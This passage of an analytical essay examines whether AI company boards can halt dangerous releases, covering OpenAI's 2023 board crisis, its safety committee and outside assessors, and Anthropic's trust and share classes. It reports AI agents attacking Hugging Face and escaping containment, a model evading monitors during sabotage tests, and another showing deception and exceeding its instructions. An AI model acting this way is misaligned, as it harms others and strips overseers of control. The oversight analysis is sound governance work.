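Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement in principle, and Altman and Brockman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Neither got his board seat back at first. D'Angelo stayed as a director, and Taylor and Summers joined him. Altman accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board.

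The old directors had partly succeeded, since Altman spent almost four months off the board and under investigation. But Campbell testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

### What made the board give way

Legally, nobody overrode the board. Piedmont Exedra reports that the directors themselves voted to reinstate Altman. They included Sutskever, who had come to fear that the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his change of side "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

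The employees' letter was the most direct cause of that fear. If the staff left, the nonprofit would still control OpenAI, but the company would have almost nobody to build or run its models. This problem doesn't arise in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, because the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate badly off. They mention a variant in which subordinates may quit if they dislike a decision, which fits that weekend at OpenAI much better.

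Microsoft's job offer made the threat believable because it meant 745 people could keep working together, for Altman, at a company that already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Otherwise they would have had to find new employers or start companies, and many might have decided to stay under Shear. In Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella explains that Microsoft wanted to keep the team from going to Google, to Musk's xAI or to a new company. Microsoft could survive OpenAI's collapse better than the nonprofit could because, Nadella said, it would still have a position in the technology.

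The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. An employee with a stake equal to 0.01 percent of the company would have owned $8.6 million on paper, and a collapse could have made it worthless. Employees therefore had a strong reason to want Altman back, but leaving would also have cost them money, because their shares would have been worth much less if most of the staff had left. Some signatories may therefore have been bluffing. The directors could have waited to see whether employees would leave, but they would have risked losing the company.

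The board explained too little to counter any of this. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to describe "an evil coup". From the board, employees had only a few sentences about candour. Nadella said he never got clear reasons either. The sworn testimony is much more specific. Fortune (2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her account makes it unlikely that a secret research breakthrough prompted the dismissal, as an early rumour claimed.

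Murati could have made the explanation more convincing, because she knew the evidence and the staff trusted her. But she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati never told her own team how much she had contributed to the decision.

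Investors also gained some influence over the next board. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined. Nadella described their input as suggestions. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, but the board had good reason to listen because it needed Microsoft's computers and goodwill.

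### Whether a better board would have won

Many people blame the directors more than the structure. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so he had reason to be harsh, but Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, largely agreed. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process, lacked experience and taken poor legal advice. A year of evidence-gathering had gone into the case against Altman, but the directors seem to have prepared much less for the weekend after his dismissal.

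The board could have secured Murati's public support before signing anything, chosen another successor whom the staff would accept, or published examples of what Altman had concealed. Warning Microsoft might have made Nadella less hostile. He said afterwards that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). But an early warning would also have given Altman's allies more time to organise, and publishing examples might have exposed the colleagues who supplied them.

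This preparation would not have removed Microsoft's licence, its ability to hire people or the staff's interest in the share sale, but it might still have been enough. If Murati had stood beside the directors on Friday and explained her concerns, some employees would probably have hesitated, and the board would have found a divided staff much easier to face than a united one. It is hard to think of another legal power over Altman that would have helped the directors more.

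The case may also be weak evidence about release decisions. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety. The directors who testified complained about information and oversight, and nobody claimed they were trying to stop a particular model. Firing a popular founder is also among the most disruptive things a board can do.

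Delaying a model disrupts a company much less than firing its chief executive, because everyone keeps their job and the board doesn't have to find a successor. The board can also give a specific reason, such as a test in which Heron planned an attack on a power grid, though it may have to keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Hundreds of people are unlikely to resign over a three-month delay. OpenAI's current safety committee has delayed models without any such revolt, and so did Altman when he delayed the open-weight model in 2025.

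A halt is harder to enforce, however, if the chief executive is determined to get around it. Suppose Fernhill's chief executive accepts the halt on Heron but gives the board incomplete reports on the next two models. The directors can complain, ask for more data and threaten dismissal, but the threat is weak if everyone at the company believes a dismissal would fail as OpenAI's did. A long series of halts could also become as disruptive as a dismissal, because staff who would tolerate three months without a launch might not tolerate eighteen.

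### What a board needs to make a halt hold

The directors' testimony suggests that a board should first make sure it will be kept informed. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure was built to resist investors but depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. The directors learned what they did because two senior executives were unhappy enough to talk, which a board can't rely on. Safer rules would require notice to the board of every release, including those that managers consider minor and those that partners make. They would also let the people who run the tests report to directors without going through the chief executive. The board could then refuse any launch for which it had not seen the evidence.

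The board also needs people who can understand the evidence. Toner compared building models to alchemy rather than chemistry, and if she is right, a test report will often be open to several interpretations. Directors who meet a few times a year need technical staff and lawyers who work only for them. In the earlier example, if such a staff raised the chance from 20 to 60 percent that Fernhill's board learned the facts for itself, decisions that went against the board's wishes because it followed its managers would fall from about 22 in 100 to about 11.

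Directors who know the facts must also be free to act on them. Altman and Brockman sat on the board that supervised them, so the others had to plan in secret. Sutskever had worked for Altman for years and owned a stake that was worth about $7 billion by 2026. He still voted for the dismissal, but he also said he had put his life into OpenAI and could not bear to see it destroyed. A director with no job, shares or close friends at the company would find it easier to stand by such a decision, but might know less about the company and have less influence with its staff.

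A halt can survive a chief executive's resignation only if someone credible is ready to take over. OpenAI's directors reportedly approached at least two other technology executives, who declined, before settling on Shear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also turned down a proposal that might have merged the two companies. A board that waits until a crisis to look for a successor will be choosing among people who can see how badly it needs them. It would do better to agree on a deputy in advance and make sure the deputy supports the company's release rules, because staff will look to that person when judging whether a halt is reasonable.

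Money and employees are the hardest to secure. Fernhill could keep a reserve that no investor can withdraw. If it spends $500 million a month more than it earns without Heron, $3 billion would cover a six-month halt. It could also avoid scheduling a sale of employees' shares just after a planned launch, so that a delay would not cost staff an expected payout. But it could not force anyone to stay. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, and a large rival can offer jobs to a whole team over a weekend. The board's best protection is to explain, well before a model is ready, which test results would lead to a halt and why. Employees who joined knowing those rules are less likely to see a halt as a coup.

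Some of these efforts would increase a board's effective power more than others. With the original figures for Fernhill, the board's effective power would rise from 36 to 45 percent if it always learned of dangers in time. Raising the chance that a halt survives from 50 to 80 percent would increase it to about 58 percent, even if the board learned no more than it does now.

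## How OpenAI's safety committee has used its power since 2025

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

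Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony and describes it as encouraging, but calls for more detail. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The reasons could vary widely, because Kolter interprets the committee's job broadly. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article's examples range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

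OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says the SSC became an independent oversight committee, with Kolter as chair, in September 2024. Peters reported at the time, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, that the committee could already delay launches over safety concerns. Kolter's two formal requests could therefore have come at any point over about 20 months, and one or both may predate the October 2025 agreements that gave the committee its present legal rights. Altman announced the July 2025 delay of OpenAI's open-weight model as the company's own decision, so it may not have been one of those requests.

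Kolter spoke of requesting delays, and managers who grant a request might still refuse an order they disliked. The delays that came from questions may be better evidence of the committee's power, because they show that it can slow a model without accusing anyone of recklessness. But managers can end these delays by supplying the data.

### Who sits on the committee

The SSC's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The agreement with California required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company on its promises to the state, reports that the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, and calls this the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors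 now sit on both boards.

The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join the SSC and attend OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer. The committee now has two members who can follow the company's discussions without owing a duty to its shareholders. Christiano is a strong choice because he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and founded a nonprofit laboratory that works on the same problem. He also advises the US government office that evaluates frontier models. The appointment will limit that work, because he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

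Christiano may still be in the minority on the committee. The SSC had four members in November 2025. If nobody has left since, it now has five, and the three besides Kolter and Christiano sit on both boards. If the committee decides by majority, those three could approve a launch that its two independent members wanted to stop.

A reasonable argument for sharing directors is that separate boards would fragment the company's governance. A Foundation board that shared no members with OpenAI Group's would learn about new models second-hand. The two boards might give executives conflicting instructions, and a chief executive who lost an argument with one could try the other. Shared directors who vote for a halt at the Foundation can also carry it out at the company. On safety issues, the mission-only clause gives them the same goal in both roles.

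This is a good argument for some overlap, but a weaker one for sharing nine of eleven directors. The Foundation's board can hardly review a launch plan independently when nine of its members also sit on the OpenAI Group board that approved it. If only five of the eleven sat on both boards, the Foundation would still have plenty of directors who knew the company well, and most of its board would not have taken part in the company's decision.

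Several directors who sit on both boards also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Altman and D'Angelo, who was a member of the SSC in 2024, among the shareholders of Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a large enough customer that OpenAI profiles it on its website.

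These ties probably have little effect on a decision about one model. A three-month delay would not endanger a $20 billion chip contract, and a bank that relies on OpenAI's models has its own reasons to want them safe. The ties would matter more if the committee wanted to hold back several models in a row, or if the directors were considering dismissing Altman, because the whole company's growth would then be at risk.

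### Part-time members and no known staff

Every member of the SSC is a part-time director. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive of its own. It might have a few unannounced analysts, but OpenAI has been under pressure to show that its oversight is serious, so it would have good reason to mention them.

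The Foundation already has contractual rights to resources and access, so the committee probably needs people to use those rights more than it needs further rights. Somebody has to decide which test to ask for, read the results and notice what the testers left out. A professor with a full-time job can do some of this before a big launch, but not for every model OpenAI trains.

The investigation after the Hugging Face incident gives an idea of the workload. The AI agents involved exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take about 583 hours, or almost three working weeks per person if divided among five members. The members would instead ask for a summary, and without staff of their own, they would have to get it from OpenAI's employees or perhaps from one of its models.

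### What the Hugging Face incident says about internal testing

Not For Private Gain says about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

OpenAI's employees had at least two chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's monitors for the models' written reasoning did not run on these tests, and the company took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

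These safety decisions did not concern releases, so the SSC could have intervened only if its unpublished contract also covers internal testing. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano as a director, it described the SSC as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". That supports reading the contract to include internal testing, but the announcement does not legally define the SSC's powers.

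If the broader interpretation is right, the committee had ten days, from 27 June to 7 July, to forbid the company to resume testing. That is about as much time as it might get before a launch. But it could have acted only if somebody had told it about the suspicious activity. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC knew before the attack about the activity or about earlier failures to contain agents. The company has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. If the members did know, they are now overseeing an inquiry that ought to examine their own conduct.

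The SSC could approve categories of test, such as those that ask a model of unknown ability to attack computer systems, because a frontier developer runs far too many tests for the committee to approve each one. It could also require OpenAI to notify it within a day whenever an agent leaves its environment. Even this narrower role might keep five part-time members busy, since California's lawsuit cites more than 80 losses of control.

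OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation, wider monitoring and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it. The evaluation is in effect a decision on whether to release the model within the company. The overview gives the committee no role in that decision and does not explain who can overrule a failed evaluation.

### Who decided about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

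OpenAI slowed, launched and withheld several models during the summer of 2026. The company and the journalists who covered it attributed some of these decisions to people or bodies other than the safety committee, even though they look like the work of a powerful committee.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or request | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| June | Stagger the release of GPT-5.6 | The US government, as a request |
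| 7 August | Slow the development of Astra | OpenAI, under its Preparedness Framework |
| 18 August | Pause some model work | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 28 September | Withhold GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, whose head of safety systems gave the reasons |

The US government's June request shows that a release can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the SSC. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had security concerns about GPT-5.6 and wanted OpenAI to open access customer by customer.

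In August OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, while it strengthened its safeguards. It could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a pause in some model work on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after the announcement.

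On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that GPT-6 Astra did meet the critical threshold and needed stronger protection. The company released the model two days later, and its managers were plainly eager to do so. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI.

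This launch would have been a good test of the SSC's independence. If the final review that Kolter described still took place, the committee must have approved Astra or at least not blocked it. It may have required changes first, but OpenAI's safety overview does not mention the committee.

The members would have faced a difficult decision. OpenAI's evidence suggested that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But it was harder to monitor. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded while carrying out sabotage tasks. Shortly before the launch, Not For Private Gain had objected that the Preparedness Framework still listed no safeguards for a model at the critical level, so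 OpenAI was improvising them.

A careful committee could have approved the launch on this evidence, since the monitoring failures came mostly from tests that told the model to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute published less comforting results 25 days later. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, so both sets of results could be right. But a committee that saw only the company's tests would have had too favourable a picture of the model.

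On the day the institute published its results, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

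Jain works for OpenAI and does not sit on the SSC. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* says OpenAI chose not to release the model, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Without a source that says the committee was involved, the credit belongs to OpenAI's management. The committee may have advised withholding the model, or even insisted on it, and Christiano may have played a part, since he had joined the committee 19 days earlier.

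The case does not show that the SSC could have overruled Altman, either. He was already urging caution, so if the committee also wanted to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, it was agreeing with him. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported on 12 September that Altman and Amodei had both called for a slower pace and that OpenAI would delay its IPO.

The decision does show that OpenAI's management will sometimes give up a launch even when doing so hurts its business. It came one day before the company's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But the harm was probably smaller than it would have been a year earlier. Jackson notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about unsafe models, and a deceptive model so soon after the Hugging Face attack might have alarmed them more than a delay. He thinks OpenAI made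 the right decision but that no private company should make such decisions, since its competitors have strong incentives to choose differently.

The SSC's defenders could argue that a veto has most of its effect before anybody uses it, because managers who expect the committee to reject a model will withdraw it themselves to avoid an embarrassing defeat. This may well have influenced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. But managers who were worried only about the model, and not about the committee, would have made the same decision.

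### Delaying a model is easier than stopping one

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC can get a release delayed when managers don't strongly object, but much weaker evidence that it could block a model that managers and investors badly wanted to sell.

Some invented numbers show how much weaker. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the SSC is strong, meaning it would usually win a serious fight, or weak, meaning it would usually lose one. Modest delays rarely start a fight, so the outsider expects a strong committee to report no pushback 90 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent of the time. After hearing Kolter, the outsider should raise the probability that the committee is strong from 50 percent to

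0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent.

Now suppose the committee blocks a launch that the chief executive has publicly promised, and the block holds for six months. If a strong committee would manage that 80 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent of the time, the probability rises to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 89 percent.

Outsiders would therefore learn far more from one contested halt than from a dozen uncontested delays, but no contested halt is publicly known. Kolter's testimony also predates the Hugging Face attack and the Astra launches, so his statement about pushback does not cover the months when OpenAI had the most to lose from a delay.

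The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee and fix the problems it raises, which is how good oversight would look most of the time. It could also mean that the committee's members avoid asking for anything that would cause a quarrel. Knowing which models were delayed, and for how long, would probably show which explanation is true. A two-month hold on a finished flagship model would be a sign that managers respect the committee, while a three-day delay to a minor update would not.

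Small delays may still help the committee in a larger dispute. If employees have seen the SSC hold up several launches for sensible reasons, a longer halt will surprise them less than Altman's dismissal did in 2023. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many employees know about the delays.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman in October to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on models until independent oversight existed. The SSC had by then been independent, at least in name, for two years, but these lawmakers evidently did not regard that arrangement as sufficient.

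### The annual mission report

OpenAI's agreements with the two states require OpenAI Group to publish a report each year on its progress towards the mission. The first report could clear up much of this. It should have come out around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. There was still no sign of it in early December, so there was no official account of what the SSC did in its first year under the agreements.

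Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and how the committee exercised its authority, and how the company kept it informed about safety incidents. It also wants specific figures for the committee's staff and funding, and to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

A list of the committee's interventions would be the most useful thing to publish. An entry such as "one model, delayed 12 days in March for further biological testing" would let outsiders compare the record with Kolter's testimony without helping anyone build a weapon. But if every delay became public, managers might treat each one as a rebuke and resist it, and committee members might hesitate to ask for one. Publishing the list a year late would avoid most of that and still show whether the committee ever stopped anything important.

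### Outside assessors

The SSC may soon have better information about OpenAI's models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards.

Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will report directly to the committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential material from the public report, but the committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also appeal to the committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions.

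This could especially help with release decisions. Transluce may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, including ones the company might later launch. The SSC will still get those results, so its members will have evidence about unreleased models from people OpenAI does not pay, although OpenAI supplies their computing power and approves which staff may take part.

The assessors will see much less than an employee does, although Altman promised them "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that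 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and the decision to let them in at all, but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

The limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees may matter most to the SSC, since the directors in 2023 depended on what senior colleagues told them in confidence. An OpenAI engineer could not confidentially warn Apollo's assessors about a model unless the company had approved the engineer in advance, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

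METR has more freedom. It will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It will look for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is less of an outside check.

None of the assessors can stop a launch, and an assessment may take longer than the time between OpenAI's releases. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in the month after GPT-6 Astra. A six-week assessment that began on the day of the first launch would have ended on 15 October, possibly after the second. The SSC could use such findings in a release decision only if the assessors started while OpenAI was still training the model, or if the committee delayed the launch until they finished.

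## Anthropic's trust and its special share classes

Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot halt a release. They hold one special share in the company, which mainly lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. To stop a dangerous model, they need directors who will vote to stop it.

The LTBT is a Delaware purpose trust rather than a nonprofit parent like the OpenAI Foundation. Its trustees must use what they hold for a stated purpose, not for named beneficiaries. Anthropic explained in 2023 that this purpose is the same as the company's own. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its public benefit purpose. They must therefore give some weight to shareholders' financial interests, while the OpenAI Foundation's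 directors owe their duty to the mission alone.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a negligent trustee, so someone else needs that right. Anthropic's original LTBT agreement gave it to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also have less power over Anthropic than over OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a nonprofit and never had to make them promises in order to restructure.

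### From 2023 to the stock market listing

Anthropic argued that it needed the trust because AI could greatly harm or benefit people who never deal with the company, while company law makes directors answer only to shareholders. Its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company tested the legal design with outside lawyers, and it replaced the committee with the trust when it closed a funding round in 2023. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

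*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust's shares let it elect a growing number of directors, based on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. The trust was to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted to be able to correct the experimental structure early on.

The trust gained a majority of Anthropic's seven board seats in April 2026, when it appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three trust directors and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and a director elected by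 investors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so if the six had split evenly over a release that summer, Dario Amodei would have decided it.

The trustees have been slow to fill their own seats too. Jason Matheny left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, left in April 2024. No new trustee joined until Richard Fontaine in June 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

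In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of share that would give its seven founders control of most shareholder votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic filed its plans to go public on 26 October. Its first amendment to the filing, on 2 November, left the governance structure unchanged (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company listed on 19 November.

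### The five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock. "General votes" in the table are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Full | Public investors, the founders and others |
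| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the directors the trust does not choose | None | A company that belongs to the seven founders |
| N | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None | The LTBT |

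Anthropic's Class N stock lets large partners invest without gaining voting rights, whereas OpenAI's Class N stock carries the power to appoint the board. When a holder sells an Anthropic Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally converts to a Class A share, which carries voting rights.

Outside investors lost their guaranteed seat on the board when Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 for a director elected by its newer investors, so that the board would always hear their views. The founders, through their share, now decide the elections for all three directors whom the trust does not choose. They may keep an investor on the board, but nobody can require them to.

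### How the founders' share works

The Class F share carries however many votes it takes to reach 50.1 percent. If Class A shareholders have A votes between them, the founders' share has

A × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

votes. Suppose that there are 10 billion Class A shares. The founders' share then carries about 10.04 billion votes, so it wins by 40 million even if every Class A share votes against it. If Anthropic sells another 5 billion Class A shares, the founders' share rises to about 15.06 billion votes and still wins.

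The founders' real margin is larger because they also own ordinary shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and could give away 98 percent without losing their say over the Class F share. The table shows a vote in which everyone else opposes the founders, still assuming 10 billion Class A shares.

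| Founders' Class A shares | Votes for the founders' side | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.68 billion | 58.5% | 41.5% |
| 20% left | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| 2% left | 50.3% | 49.7% |

Anthropic warns public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, so those charities would not vote against the founders either.

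The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, their company must divide the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split evenly over a shareholder resolution that 70 percent of Class A votes favoured, the founders' company would cast 70 percent of its votes in favour, and the resolution would pass. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority, so the rule matters mainly when a founder has left or abstains, or when there are more than two choices.

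The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story on KSL. Investors might need three annual meetings to replace those three directors, and the trust would still choose the other four.

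### Whether the trust can stop a model

Anthropic's trustees work through the directors they elect and the advice they give. The trust's Class T share has no general vote, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but this is true only indirectly.

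The board, by contrast, can stop a release. In 2023 Anthropic said its board could weigh harm to the public in decisions such as whether to deploy a particular AI system. But nothing obvious in the prospectus requires executives to ask the board first. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Without one, a launch could go ahead while the board was still undecided.

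The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions, which gives the trustees time to urge their directors to object. loops found that, in the charter that applied shortly before the listing, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Launching a hosted model is probably not a transfer, because no copy leaves the company. The clause seems better suited to a sale of the model, or perhaps to a licence that gives another company a copy.

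The trustees are more likely to hear about a launch through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and safeguarding increasingly capable models. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before acting. The policy set no minimum notice period, so an email the day before a launch might have been enough.

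A later version of the policy gave the trust a larger role. Trustees can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, they approve the choice of reviewers, and they receive regular safety briefings. An outside review could alert them to a danger that Anthropic's staff had missed or played down. But none of these rights requires the company to wait for the trustees' agreement. The policy is also not part of the charter, and under the 2024 version the board could change it after consulting the trust.

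The policy may soon matter for more than releases. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that Rijo says could trigger extra safety rules. A model that speeds up Anthropic's own research could be dangerous before any customer uses it. The trust's dependence on directors has an advantage here, because a board can stop training or restrict internal use, while a veto over releases alone would not cover either.

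### A disputed release at Anthropic

Suppose Heron were Anthropic's model. Testers report on 1 March, and Dario Amodei accepts the new filters and plans to launch on the 15th. He informs the board and the trust on the 12th. The trustees read the report, disagree with his decision, and phone the four directors they elected. Two of those directors, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, would probably know the most about the issue, since they were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October.

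The board meets on the 14th. If the three directors whom the founders elected support the launch, a halt needs all four of the trust's directors. One doubter is enough to defeat it. If each of the four had a 90 percent chance of voting for a halt, and they decided independently, the chance of getting all four votes would be

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66 percent.

At 80 percent each, the odds would be only 41 percent. People who have read the same report and talked to each other tend to agree, so the real odds would be higher. But a bare majority leaves no room for a director who is ill, conflicted or unsure, or for an empty seat like the one in the summer of 2026.

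If one of the four votes to launch, the trustees can remove that director. To stop the launch, they would have to lose faith in somebody they chose, find a replacement, and get the new director to understand the evidence, all in one night. They are more likely to manage it in the following weeks. A new majority could then withdraw Heron, provided it was a hosted model.

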